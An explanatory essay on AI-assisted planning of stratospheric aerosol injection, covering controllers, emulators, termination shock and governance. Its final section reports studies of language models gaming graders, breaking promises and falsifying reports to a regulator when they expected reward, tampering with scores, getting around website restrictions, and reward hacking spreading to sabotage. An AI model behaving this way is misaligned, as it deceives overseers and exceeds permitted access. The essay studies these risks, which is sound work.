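The third task shows how easily an objective can become too narrow. Quan and colleagues imagined a deployment meant to protect tropical countries from dangerous heat, and they rewarded the network only for temperature within 30° of the equator. Temperatures in the other half of the Earth's surface no longer affected the reward, and neither did rainfall anywhere. The network used less aerosol overall, again with a surge at the start, and easily beat the constant layer. Its score was much further from the limit set by natural variability than in the other two tasks, so a better strategy for the tropics probably exists. If so, more training or a better algorithm would improve the tropical temperature score, but the reward still wouldn't measure the effects on people elsewhere.

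### The cost of searching

Trial and error takes a lot of computing. Quan and colleagues estimate that training in a modern climate model would take about 3,000 simulated years, or two months on 2,000 processors. Dubey and colleagues, whose optimizer cooled bands of ocean directly, used a search that needs less computing. Their climate model is differentiable, so a single backward calculation shows how a small change in each lever would affect the score. Because weather is chaotic, these calculations become too noisy to trust beyond about two weeks. The optimizer therefore plans eight days ahead, applies the result, and repeats. This method held land temperatures near their target for two years.

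Varying the cooling over time gave almost no benefit over a constant plan with the same average pattern. This is compatible with the surge that Quan's network learned, because Dubey and colleagues scored only the final year, after the climate had settled. Their model also sets the ocean temperature directly, so there is no stored heat to overcome.

The number of cooling bands the optimizer could adjust mattered much more. With three bands instead of five, and the same broader objective that penalizes errors in the temperature pattern, the optimizer removed about three quarters of the warming on land, but the rainfall pattern over land was no closer to normal than it would have been with no intervention.

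## What a temperature target leaves out of solar geoengineering

A broader objective can correct some of the rainfall errors that a temperature target leaves, but SAI also carries risks that a climate controller doesn't measure. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, a Carnegie Endowment collection on the politics of geoengineering, notes that people often define success as limiting or reversing the rise in global average temperature. A programme could meet that definition while the sea grew more acidic, the ozone layer thinned and governments came into conflict over how much to cool.

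### Acidic oceans and the ozone layer

About a quarter of the carbon dioxide that people emit dissolves in the sea and forms carbonic acid, which uses up the carbonate that corals and shellfish build with. The pH of surface water has dropped by about 0.1 since the industrial revolution. The scale is logarithmic, so this means about 26% more hydrogen ions. High emissions could lower pH by a further 0.3 by 2100, which would double today's hydrogen ion concentration.

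SAI barely affects ocean acidification because it leaves the carbon dioxide in the air, and the score of the controller that Kravitz and colleagues tested does not include acidity. Supporters of SAI research accept the chemistry but reply that cooler water would spare corals some of the heat that bleaches them, and that SAI is meant to accompany emission cuts, which would slow acidification. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) likewise describes SAI as a way to limit warming while emission cuts and carbon removal take effect.

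Sulphate particles harm ozone by providing surfaces on which chlorine, left over from banned refrigerants, turns into forms that destroy it. Ozone over the northern mid-latitudes fell by roughly 5% after the Pinatubo eruption. The loss from SAI would depend on how much aerosol was used and how much chlorine remained. Chlorine is slowly declining, so the same spraying would do less damage in 2080 than in 2030. SAI is usually expected to delay the ozone layer's recovery, though *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* (2021), a study of SAI's worst cases, warns that a poor choice of aerosol could deplete ozone on a large scale. Other particles might do less harm, but sulphate is the only material whose effects have been observed at scale, after volcanic eruptions.

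### If the spraying stops

Sulphur particles fall out of the stratosphere within about two years, according to *Reflecting Sunlight May Be More Cost-Effective Than Cutting Methane* (2026) from CSEi, a University of Chicago research initiative. Spraying must therefore continue for as long as the warming it is meant to cancel persists. If spraying stops suddenly, the hidden warming returns rapidly, which researchers call termination shock.

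If steady stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) has kept the world 1 °C cooler for 50 years and then stops, about 0.8 °C of that warming returns in the first decade, according to a simple two-layer model of the ocean with typical settings. That is more than three times the current rate of warming. By the same scaling, stopping the Kravitz programme in 2099, when it was offsetting almost 5 °C, would bring roughly 4 °C of warming in a decade. A detailed climate model would give somewhat different figures.

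The controller's error is close to zero whether it is masking 1 °C or 5 °C of warming, so the temperature record does not show that the danger is growing. *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* calls this a latent risk, which stays dormant until something else triggers it.

Those who favour research reply that an interruption need not cause rapid warming. Serious warming takes several months to begin, and resuming the spraying within that time would prevent it. Governments would have good reason to keep spare aircraft, and they could end a programme safely by phasing it out over decades. This is a good answer to a strike or the loss of an airbase, but a weaker one to a nuclear war or severe pandemic that destroyed the ability to resume, because rapid warming would then follow an existing disaster.

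Limiting how much warming SAI hides would reduce this danger. *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* judges the risks of a small, well-coordinated programme to be negligible, but heavy reliance on SAI to be imprudent.

### Why a planner would spray instead of cutting emissions

If a controller holds the temperature exactly at its target, an extra tonne of carbon dioxide causes no measured warming, because the controller offsets it with a little more aerosol. A planner with no objective beyond that target would cut emissions only where doing so cost less than spraying.

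Suppose the planner wants to avoid 0.1 °C of warming. A thousand billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warm the world by about 0.45 °C, so the planner would have to prevent about 220 billion tonnes of emissions. At $100 a tonne, this would cost $22 trillion. SRM360's *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI* puts the cost of a planetary programme at tens of billions of dollars a year. If a full degree of cooling costs $20 billion a year, a tenth of a degree costs $2 billion. Paying that every year forever has a present value of about $45 billion at the 4.4% discount rate implied by Nordhaus's weights. On these figures, cutting emissions costs almost 500 times as much as spraying, but the comparison leaves out acidification, termination shock and the people whom fossil-fuel pollution kills.

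CSEi similarly compares SAI with cutting methane and suggests that SAI may be the cheaper way to limit near-term warming. Even if that is correct, it could be a poor guide to policy, because the cost per degree of cooling leaves out another benefit of cutting methane. Methane also helps form ozone near the ground, where it damages lungs and crops.

Real governments may not behave like this planner. *It's Not the Climate, Stupid*, an essay on how SAI could go wrong politically, cites a few game-theory studies in which the prospect of SAI makes a climate agreement easier, though possibly with smaller emission cuts. Some supporters also argue that serious talk of SAI could frighten governments into cutting emissions faster. There is little direct evidence either way, because no government has SAI to rely on. But if governments delay cuts and SAI then fails, they can't undo the delay. In the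 Centre for Future Generations' study, a panel of 22 experts consistently paired the deployments it found defensible with faster emission cuts.

### Comparing one risk with another

Warming is dangerous too, so many supporters of research answer these objections by arguing that the fair test is to compare a world with SAI to one without it. This is called risk-risk analysis. An example with invented numbers shows what the comparison depends on.

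Suppose warming without SAI would do 100 units of harm. SAI that works as planned reduces the harm to 40, while SAI that stops suddenly raises it to 200. If *p* is the chance of a sudden stop, the expected harm with SAI is 40 + 160*p*. This is less than 100 if *p* is below 37.5%, so SAI looks better than warming without it.

That calculation assumes that emissions would be the same in both worlds. If governments would have cut emissions further without the prospect of SAI, the harm without SAI might be only 80, and SAI would be the better choice only if *p* were below 25%. The calculation also leaves out other options, such as faster cuts and better flood defences. If those could bring the harm down to 60, *p* would have to be below 12.5%.

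The figure of 40 is also optimistic, because most simulations assume a single well-meaning planner who runs the programme competently for decades. Analysts who expect governments to fail at cutting emissions can't simply assume that the same governments will manage SAI well. A total also doesn't show who is harmed, since SAI could cut it from 100 to 40 while causing droughts in countries that would otherwise have escaped them.

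Someone who wants to avoid the worst outcome would reject SAI in this example however small *p* is, because 200 is worse than 100. But they would favour SAI if the worst case of unchecked warming were worse than 200, which nobody can rule out.

Defenders add that refusing SAI also harms people. The physicist David Keith and his colleagues argue that the health risks of sulphate particles are much smaller than the harm from not deploying geoengineering, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Keith points out that more than a century of research has shown roughly how deadly sulphuric acid pollution is. This is a strong reply to anyone who treats refusal as harmless, because people who die in a heatwave that SAI would have prevented count as much as those whom the particles kill.

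However, the number of people harmed by refusing SAI depends on how far governments would cut emissions without it, which nobody can observe, just as nobody can observe the baseline of a forest project. The argument also supports research more clearly than deployment. *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* (2025), which Keith co-wrote with Horton and Smith, examines a programme that cools the planet by 1 °C by 2050 and says that such rapid cooling would not be sensible.

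### Who would choose the temperature

Suppose one group of countries wants 1 °C of cooling, a second wants 0.5 °C and a third wants none. Each group can add particles but none can remove them, so the group that wants the most cooling, which economists call a free driver, decides for everyone.

Giving the others a way to warm the planet might deter the free driver, but it could also lead to escalation. The Kravitz controller responds to the sum of all past errors. If two rival groups ran such controllers with different targets, one cooling and the other warming, at least one would always miss its target, so their efforts would keep growing until one side ran out of capacity or gave up.

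How likely a country is to act alone depends partly on what it can build. Horton and colleagues estimate that 1 °C of cooling by 2050 would take airbases in the tropics or subtropics of both hemispheres and about a hundred or more specialized high-altitude aircraft, which don't exist yet. They count ten states that could develop the fleet and only two, the United States and China, that could keep it flying against strong opposition. Billionaires and large companies might be able to afford the programme, but aircraft makers depend too heavily on their governments to defy them.

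*Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026), from Harvard's Salata Institute, also concludes that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature. But more than half of the climate researchers in a *New Scientist* poll cited by HeraldNet expected a rogue actor to drive deployment. For large, rapid programmes, the argument that rogue actors lack the capability is better evidence than a poll, though smaller programmes are easier. SRM360 says that modified aircraft could cool the polar regions from lower altitudes. Even then, Wake Smith, one of Horton's co-authors, expects the airports alone to cost about $15 billion, according to Harvard Magazine's *Emergency Response to Climate Tipping Points* (2024).

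If only two states can act alone, much depends on whether they agree. Horton and colleagues compare this with Project West Ford, in which the US military put a belt of tiny copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. The Soviet Union threatened to destroy the experiment in 1962, but the United States went ahead in 1963. A dispute over SAI could last for decades and affect harvests. Kelkar (2026) writes in *Weather sovereignty* that Washington and Beijing are beginning to treat atmospheric modification as a matter of national security.

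Whoever deploys stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) might not be trying to improve the climate. An oil exporter could use SAI to justify selling more oil, or an army might want frozen ground for its vehicles. *It's Not the Climate, Stupid* describes an exercise in which participants wrote stories about SAI going wrong. In one story, speculators sold so many cooling credits that the planet became too cold. In another, people lost control of the climate target after handing the programme to an AI. These stories are useful for testing rules, but they provide little evidence of how likely such events are.

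The Centre for Future Generations wrote four scenarios for 2036, drawing on more than 250 policymakers, scientists and others. It concluded that politics may drive decisions more than climate science. It warned that states without their own experts may negotiate from a weaker position, whether they want to stop stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) or start it. ARIA, a British research agency that funds work on SAI, supported the study.

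### Stardust and its customers

Stardust Solutions, a US-Israeli company, has raised $75 million since 2023. *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* (Hiar, 2026) reports that the company plans to reflect sunlight with tiny silica particles and hopes to make billions of dollars. *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026) reports that it wants governments as customers. Its chief executive said in 2025 that the company would not deploy anything until governments authorized it. The company had planned to test its particles inside an aircraft in April 2026, but SRM360's *Stardust* lists the status, dates and location of its outdoor experiments as undisclosed.

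Yanai Yedvab, who runs Stardust, told DW that governments might decide in ten years that they need this technology and find the research unfinished. That is a reasonable case for the research, but not necessarily for a private company doing it. Keith told DW that he is sceptical of private money where "the whole issue is trust". Stardust is seeking a patent on its particle and has worked with a law firm to lobby the US government.

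Stardust's promise to wait for governments doesn't remove its financial incentive. A company that sells particles would earn more if governments sprayed more and for longer, and would lose business if they cut emissions fast enough to stop spraying. Kushnir (2026), a co-author of Stardust's papers, argues in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* that any decision will need measurement tools, which engineered particles could help to build. Better measurement would help both supporters and opponents of SAI, but carbon markets show the risk of letting the seller control it. The Centre for Future Generations recommends independent monitoring, which would be useful to countries whatever their view of SAI.

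### Existing and proposed rules

No treaty specifically bans or licenses peaceful SAI.

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | What it does or would do |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental Modification Convention | In force since 1978 | Bans hostile uses with severe, lasting or widespread effects |
| Decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity | Adopted in 2010, not binding | Asks governments to avoid geoengineering that may harm biodiversity, except small controlled studies |
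| Tennessee and Florida laws | In force | Ban deployment in those states |
| Mexico's national ban | Announced in 2023 | Would ban deployment |
| Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement | Proposed | Would end public funding for developing the technology |

The 2010 decision, often called a moratorium, has no penalties, and the United States never joined the convention. Lazard reports that the UN Environment Assembly has considered two resolutions on solar geoengineering and adopted neither. Poulin counts more than 44 proposed bans in US states, some of which conflate SAI with cloud seeding or with the "chemtrails" conspiracy theory.

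Research codes are voluntary. The American Geophysical Union, a scientific society, published ethical principles for climate-intervention research in 2024, but it can't stop a company that ignores them. Funders have more power over the work they pay for. SRM360's *Natural Materials for Stratospheric Aerosol Injection* describes a balloon flight, funded by ARIA, that will expose mineral dust to the stratosphere in an open box and bring it back without releasing any.

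Supporters of the Non-Use Agreement want to stop the technology before anyone depends on it. Those who favour research reply that a ban would leave governments ignorant in an emergency and might push the work towards militaries and private firms. Small experiments could test a particle's chemistry, which would help assess its effect on ozone, but they can't show the regional effects of full deployment or how governments would behave once SAI made emission cuts seem less urgent.

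## Plans that are optimal only inside a climate model

Anyone planning full-scale aerosol injection has to use a climate model to search for a good plan, because small trials reveal too little. Even an objective that included everything people care about would not ensure that the chosen plan works as well in the real climate, because the optimizer scores each plan by what happens in the simulation.

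In *Comparing stratospheric aerosol injection strategy optimization in CESM and UKESM*, Brody, MacMartin and colleagues (2026) optimized injection in two climate models, the American CESM and the British UKESM. Meeting the same goals takes injection focused on low latitudes in CESM and on high latitudes in UKESM. A planner with only one of these models would get a precise answer and no sign that the other model gives a very different one.

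The models differ mainly in where greenhouse gases warm the planet, and much less in how they respond to the aerosols. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in both of two models low-latitude injection cools the Arctic by 1.5 °C per degree of global cooling, and high-latitude injection cools it by 4 °C. But a degree of global warming heats the Arctic by 2 °C in model A and 3.5 °C in model B. If a share *x* of the global cooling comes from high-latitude injection, the Arctic cools by 1.5 + 2.5*x* °C per degree, so the best *x*, which cancels the Arctic warming, is 20% in model A and 80% in model B.

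Each plan is perfect in the model it was optimized in. For every degree of warming cancelled, plan A leaves the Arctic 1.5 °C too warm in model B, and plan B leaves it 1.5 °C too cold in model A. An even split between the plans would leave the Arctic off by 0.75 °C in both models.

Brody and colleagues also looked for a smaller set of latitudes that works in both models. Injecting at 15° and 60° in each hemisphere did reasonably well in both, and they suggest this set for future comparisons between models. It could also help a planner, because the same airbases would serve under either model. The right amount to inject at each latitude could still differ.

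### One controller, two climates

In an earlier study, *Comparison of UKESM1 and CESM2 simulations*, Henry, Haywood and colleagues (2023) ran the standard three-target controller in both models from 2035 to 2070, injecting at 15° and 30° in each hemisphere. In CESM2 it met its targets. In UKESM1 it needed about ten years to bring the global mean and the north–south contrast into line. It never restored the difference between the equator and the poles, and the Arctic stayed too warm.

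By 2070, 82% of the aerosol injection in CESM2 was in the Southern Hemisphere, compared with 27% in UKESM1. In CESM2, extra carbon dioxide thins the clouds over the Southern Hemisphere, and part of the North Atlantic barely warms, so the south needs more cooling. UKESM1 doesn't have this cool patch in the Atlantic. The total injection was also about 50% larger in UKESM1, where the particles fall out sooner.

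The controller's split of injection between the hemispheres has also changed across versions of CESM. At first it was about even. After modellers revised how the model represents land, the controller injected more in the north. In CESM2 it injects more in the south, partly because those simulations assume lower emissions.

### Training a planner on an imitation

Training a reinforcement learning agent on an emulator instead of the climate model itself adds another layer of error, but is much faster. Experiments with several learning agents often run for ten million steps. At the speeds measured in *Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, that would take about 25 days with CICERO-SCM, the simple climate model that the paper's emulator imitates, and less than five hours with the emulator.

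To train this emulator, the team started from a middle-of-the-road emissions scenario and randomly varied the yearly growth of five kinds of emissions, including methane and sulphur dioxide, by up to 7.5% in either direction. They ran the 20,000 resulting pathways through CICERO-SCM and taught the network to predict each year's temperature from that year's emissions and those of the previous 65 years. The agents that later used the emulator could change growth by at most 5% a year, so no single year's decision could fall outside the training range.

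A long run of decisions might still lead an optimizer to futures unlike any in the training data, even if it never breaks the yearly limit. Random changes mostly cancel out over time, whereas a planner can push in the same direction every year. Keeping growth 5% below the baseline for all 35 years of the simulation would leave emissions at about 17% of the baseline, since 0.95³⁵ ≈ 0.17. By a rough calculation, the lowest of 20,000 random pathways for any one gas would be at about a third of the baseline by then.

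The best check is to test the emulator on the futures that the agents actually visit. The team replayed 1,000 of those pathways through CICERO-SCM and compared the temperatures. They also tested whether the emulator and the simulator ranked the pathways in the same order, using Kendall's *τ*:

*τ* = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs)

A *τ* of 1 means perfect agreement. In a game with ten dissimilar countries, the most accurate network scored 0.997, so only about 750 of the 499,500 pairs were in the wrong order. In a simpler game with four identical countries, the team was also able to train agents on CICERO-SCM itself, and those agents settled on the same policy.

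These results are good, but an emulator's test score can clearly understate its errors on the pathways an optimizer chooses. In the simpler game, a different type of network made errors three times as large on the agents' pathways as on ordinary test data, though they were still only about 0.002 °C. The ranking test also has gaps. It compares pathways only by temperature, although the agents' reward includes costs, and it can't reveal a good policy that the agents never tried because the emulator misjudged it. The team does not claim that the two sets of policies would always match.

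### What the training data leave out

Standard emissions scenarios are poor training data for emulating aerosol injection because greenhouse gases and sulphur pollution tend to rise and fall together. Suppose every scenario pairs each extra unit of carbon dioxide with an extra unit of sulphur, and together they add one unit of warming. An emulator could fit these data by learning that carbon dioxide adds 2 units and sulphur removes 1, or that carbon dioxide adds 5 and sulphur removes 4. Both versions would pass any test on similar scenarios, but their predictions for adding sulphur alone, as aerosol injection does, differ by a factor of four.

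*Optimal scenario design for climate emulation* (Womack, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) reports an error of this kind. An emulator trained on six standard scenarios overestimated the cooling from sulphur, and in a geoengineering scenario it predicted too little warming once injection began. A planner who trusted it would inject too little. The test was extreme, because the simple climate model behind it treats all sulphur as short-lived pollution near the ground and needed unrealistic amounts to produce the cooling.

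Their remedy is to design the training data. They train an emulator on one emissions pathway, measure its errors on a set of target scenarios, calculate how small changes to the pathway would alter those errors, adjust the pathway and repeat. With all the main pollutants included, an emulator trained on a single pathway designed this way typically had about half the error of one trained on the six standard scenarios. Many of the test scenarios, including the geoengineering one, were also among the targets, which makes the result look better than it otherwise would. A fairer test used a more complex climate model that had not been used in the design. In that test, two designed pathways did about 33% better than the six standard ones on a separate set of policy scenarios, though only for carbon dioxide.

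This method is also vulnerable to narrow objectives. When the team designed the pathway for just two idealized experiments, the emulator's error across all the scenario sets rose by a median of 780%.

Another remedy is to train on simulations of aerosol injection itself. *Spatiotemporal Pyramid Flow Matching for Climate Emulation* introduces a dataset that includes some, but they come from only two models, UKESM and a version of CESM. The paper's emulator was trained on the CESM injection runs and tested on the UKESM run. Its error there was about 30% larger than on an ordinary UKESM scenario, and performance was worst near the start. That is respectable for an emulator that had seen no aerosol injection in UKESM. But its task was easier than the one a planner would give it, because it received the thickness of the aerosol layer as an input and did not have to predict where the particles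 would go. The paper also warns that the emulator may not generalize to extreme conditions, and an optimizer may well choose plans that produce them.

More data won't fix every fault in an emulator. *Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators* (Mahesh, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested an emulator from the Allen Institute for AI on a sudden change in carbon dioxide. Quadrupling the gas warms the lower atmosphere by roughly 0.1 °C a day almost everywhere. Storms cause larger changes, but they never warm the whole planet at once. The standard emulator used information from the whole globe to predict rain at each place, and got the response wrong. A redesigned version, trained on exactly the same data, used only the air above and around each place. It got the change in global rainfall right, but still divided the change between land and sea differently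 from the physics-based model.

Mahesh and colleagues propose requiring an emulator to pass such a comparison before anyone uses it to study climate change. The same rule would make sense for aerosol injection, which also affects the whole planet at once. But passing would show only that the emulator matches a climate model. Nobody can compare that model with the real world under aerosol injection until deployment has begun.

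### The real world runs only once

Even then, weather would make the comparison slow. Suppose a region's average temperature varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, and the best plan would bring it 0.2 °C closer to its target than a decent plan. Averaging over *n* independent years reduces the noise to 0.5/√*n*, so the 0.2 °C difference would be twice the noise after 25 years. A difference of 0.05 °C would take 400 years to reach the same ratio.

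Nobody can average over repeated runs of the real world, so telling the two plans apart takes years of observations. Brody and colleagues noted in their 2025 study that the effects of injection grow with the amount of cooling while natural variability does not, so the wait is longest early in a deployment. Half as much cooling would halve the difference between the two plans and lengthen the wait from 25 years to 100.

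Larger differences can be detected sooner. Petchetti and Visioni cite one simulation study in which aerosol injection could be detected after about five years from land temperatures alone. In another, it took about two years to identify which of seven latitudes an uncoordinated actor was using. Their own five strategies, which share a temperature target, took 8 to 14 years to tell apart. More cooling made identification easier. Their classifier, trained on simulations that hold warming to 1 °C, never gave the correct multi-latitude strategy a probability above 0.41 when the target was 1.5 °C, but gave it up to 0.91 when the target was 0.5 °C.

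Petchetti and Visioni trained and tested their classifier on CESM alone. An observer of the real climate would also have to allow for the model being wrong, which could make the wait longer.

Missing the very best plan usually does little harm. The same noise can also keep people from noticing that a plan is slowly going wrong, which is a more serious concern.

### How much feedback can correct

Engineers can reply that feedback corrects a model's mistakes, as it did in simulation when the standard controller began with a wrong forecast for the Southern Ocean. Brody and colleagues expected in 2025 that reaching a predicted optimum would probably require feedback even inside the same model. A slow start would leave time to learn, and in their 2026 study they expect uncertainty about the right strategy to shrink during a deployment. Some of that learning doesn't require releasing aerosols.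 Henry and colleagues point out that better estimates of future Arctic warming would help in choosing a strategy.

Feedback works only if the available adjustments have distinct effects. In UKESM1, injecting sulphur dioxide at 15°N cools the planet in nearly the same pattern as injecting it at 30°N. Suppose the north is 0.02 °C too warm relative to the south. If moving a million tonnes from one latitude to another changes that contrast by 0.05 °C, the controller has to move 0.4 million tonnes, but if it changes the contrast by only 0.002 °C, the controller has to move 10 million.

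Something similar happened in the simulation after 2055. The Arctic kept warming, so the controller moved more of the injection to 15°N. This barely changed the contrast, so it moved even more there. The controller could adjust how much it injected at each latitude, but not the latitudes themselves, which modellers had originally chosen using CESM. Adding 60°, as in the newer four-latitude set, might help, but someone would have to notice the problem and provide the aircraft.

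A controller can also respond to weather as if it were an error in the plan. *Quantifying the Impact of Internal Variability on the CESM2 Control Algorithm* examines how natural swings and volcanic eruptions change the amount that a controller injects. The controller formula given earlier, with its factors of 0.028, can be applied to an El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific. If El Niño makes one year 0.15 °C warmer than the target, the correction is 0.028 × 0.15 + 0.028 × 0.15 = 0.0084, about three-quarters of a normal year's planned growth in the aerosol layer. Even if the temperature returns to its target the next year, half of that correction remains until cooler years cancel the warm one, because the formula adds up past errors.

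Changes in rainfall are even harder to attribute. If the monsoon fails in the third year of a deployment, the cause could be the aerosols, greenhouse warming or chance, and each calls for a different response. A controller that reacts at once will mostly be responding to random variation in the weather, but waiting until the cause is clear could leave a real error in place for decades. Slow parts of the climate, such as the deep ocean, would keep responding to that error after the controller had corrected it.

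## What AI adds to the risk of narrow objectives

The argument that AI would make narrow objectives more dangerous has five steps:

1. Climate objectives leave out things that people care about.
2. A stronger search finds more of the plans that score well by sacrificing those things.
3. AI systems search more strongly than agencies and firms do.
4. People will defer to the plans that AI systems produce.
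5. Nobody will be able to undo some of the harm by the time it shows.

The worst outcome requires all five steps to hold. If each were 80% likely given the ones before it, that outcome would be about 33% likely. Most of the steps can be partly true, though, in which case the argument can still support a smaller risk.

### Gaps in the objective

Few people dispute that climate objectives are incomplete, and collecting more data doesn't always help. Thomas and Uminsky describe researchers who searched medical records for the best predictors of stroke. Accidental injuries and colonoscopies ranked near the top, though neither is a plausible risk factor. The records showed who had been diagnosed, so the model was largely identifying people who see doctors often. A model trained on certified carbon savings could similarly learn what developers manage to certify.

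But an objective that leaves something out can be harmless. Minimizing the tonnage of aerosol happened to favour reasonable latitudes in Brody's simulations. Planners also work under laws and budgets that their objectives don't mention, so a forestry agency told to maximize stored carbon still can't seize farms.

### Whether more search finds more gaps

Suppose one plan in 10,000 scores well by exploiting a gap between the stated objective and the intended goal. A team that considers 50 plans has a 0.5% chance of finding one. A program that tests a million will find about 100, and will rank them near the top because they score well. The same search also finds better plans that don't exploit such a gap, and the theorems on proxies show that either effect can outweigh the other.

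Researchers can observe this in language models. Reinforcement learning rewards these models for outputs that a grader, usually an automated one, scores highly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research, examines whether more of this training makes a model more inclined to seek high scores from its grader. The study used copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

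Telling a model what its grader rewards is a poor test, because a capable model may treat the statement as a trick. The team instead trained each copy of the model further on one of two sets of invented memos, articles and papers. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that insists on honesty. The other described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that insists on finishing the task at all costs. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use an editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish a coding job.

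| Copy of the model | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late copy was more honest than the other when it believed that honesty was to its advantage, and far less honest when it believed the opposite. The result was similar in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. Such falsification is uncomfortably close to what a carbon registry would want an AI system to avoid.

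The team also ran a milder version in which the grader and other authorities disagreed about coding style. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the grader's influence grew during training, while preferences between the other authorities changed little. However, the growth was clear on only two of the four main sets, and results on the other two were mixed. None of these copies had the safety training that a released model receives.

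Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. Reward hacking means taking unintended actions that score well. A game-playing program that steers a boat in circles for points can do this without any concept of reward. Reward-seeking means reasoning about what would score well and acting on that reasoning. A reward-seeking model may behave perfectly if it expects the grader to catch any cheating. If asked to draft a forest project's baseline, such a model might be careful only with the figures that auditors check and choose the rest to favor the project.

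Training could favour that habit because it is useful across many kinds of task. If a model trains equally often on 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind can earn reward in at most 1% of the training, but working out what the grader checks can help in all of it. *Physics of RL* explores this with a mathematical toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even when it starts out rare. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, provides a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so researchers can test such arguments quantitatively.

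On this account, Quan's aerosol network is unlikely to be a reward-seeker, because it was trained on only one narrow kind of task. A general-purpose model trained on thousands of different tasks could learn to seek reward and still do so when someone asks it to plan a climate programme.

Stronger search can also go wrong without a visible drop in performance. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) used four test environments in which models could learn shortcuts, such as overstating how correct their answers were or tampering with a score they could access. In some cases the normal performance score held steady or improved as the shortcut spread, so monitoring that score alone would not have revealed the problem.

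Not all the evidence agrees with these results. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the Højmark result on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish copies from before and after this kind of training, but the effect did not appear. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, and had more trouble than expected getting models to cheat. Models in the Qwen 3 family learned to cheat very slowly unless asked to look for exploits, while OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models learned much more readily.

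Newer models may also cheat less. Højmark and colleagues cite the evaluation group METR, which had recorded its highest cheating rate for any public model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By December, Cawley (2026) was reporting in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is an improvement, but it doesn't show whether these models no longer aim for the grader's approval or have become better at earning it honestly when someone is checking. The difference matters because an AI climate planner would often work where nobody can check.

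More search finds more gaps in some systems, but a model's training method seems to matter as much as the amount of training.

### Software against thousands of developers

Thomas and Uminsky argue that AI is "particularly efficient (even too efficient!)" at optimizing metrics. It is unclear whether AI does this better than a motivated company. They also describe how the American bank Wells Fargo treated the number of products sold to each customer as a sign of a lasting relationship. Under intense pressure to raise that number, employees opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts without the customers' consent. A carbon credit market has thousands of developers, each with local knowledge and money at stake, and together they are already very effective at finding ways to earn credits.

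Software has a clear advantage when it can test plans quickly. Suppose a crediting method has five inputs and the rules allow six values for each, which makes 6⁵ = 7,776 combinations. A consultant might try a dozen, while a program can try them all in a second. A spreadsheet could do this part, but a language model could also read the rules, find a published study to justify each value, and write the case for it, work that used to take a consultant weeks. The whole exercise would then be worthwhile for small developers as well as large ones.

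AI's advantage shrinks when a plan has to be tried in the real world, because a program cannot test a plan's effect on a real monsoon. Nobody has shown that Quan's network performs better than the standard aerosol controller.

AI systems may also try things that people would treat as off limits. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models, while working on assigned tasks, got around restrictions on real websites or submitted a form they should not have. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. An official who faced the same barriers would probably have asked for access or given up, and much environmental regulation relies on people responding this way.

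None of this requires an AI system with hostile aims, since reward hacking alone would be enough to cause trouble in climate planning. Researchers disagree about whether reward hacking leads to hostile aims. MacDiarmid, Hubinger and colleagues (2025) found that a model which learned to reward hack in Anthropic's real coding environments went on to co-operate with malicious actors and attempt sabotage. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained two other models on varied coding tasks that invited cheating. Both went on to cheat on new kinds of task, but did not show the extreme behaviour.

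### Who would overrule the plan

No government has an AI climate planner, so nobody knows how far officials would defer to one. The nearest precedent is their treatment of older models, which they have followed in some cases but not others. The Environmental Protection Agency relied on modelled land-use figures when it approved corn ethanol, and some governments used the DICE model to price a tonne of carbon. But governments never adopted the 3.5 °C of warming that was once the optimum in DICE.

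This suggests that officials resist a model's guidance on headline goals but rely on it for technical inputs that few people read. An AI planner would make thousands of these technical choices, such as how to weight rainfall against temperature or which years to use as a reference.

Deferring can also be sensible. Suppose an AI system chooses correctly between two options 95% of the time, an official 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in 23 cases out of 100, and the AI will be right in 19 of those. An official who always defers therefore avoids 19 mistakes and makes 4 new ones.

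The 95% must come from scoring the AI's past choices, most likely against the stated objective. Years of excellent temperature control are good evidence that a planner can control temperature, but almost no evidence of how it affects rainfall, which its objective omits. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* likens the work of an AI that becomes skilled at making things look good to a Potemkin village. A planner's record could mislead in the same way even if the planner didn't intend to deceive anyone, because reviewers would be judging it by the same number it was optimizing.

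Deference has limits. Farmers who lose a harvest will complain whatever the official figures show, and countries that oppose a programme will hire their own modellers. People are least likely to object when they don't know that the plan caused their loss, and that could be true of nearly everyone harmed by a change in rainfall.

### Harm that outlasts the mistake

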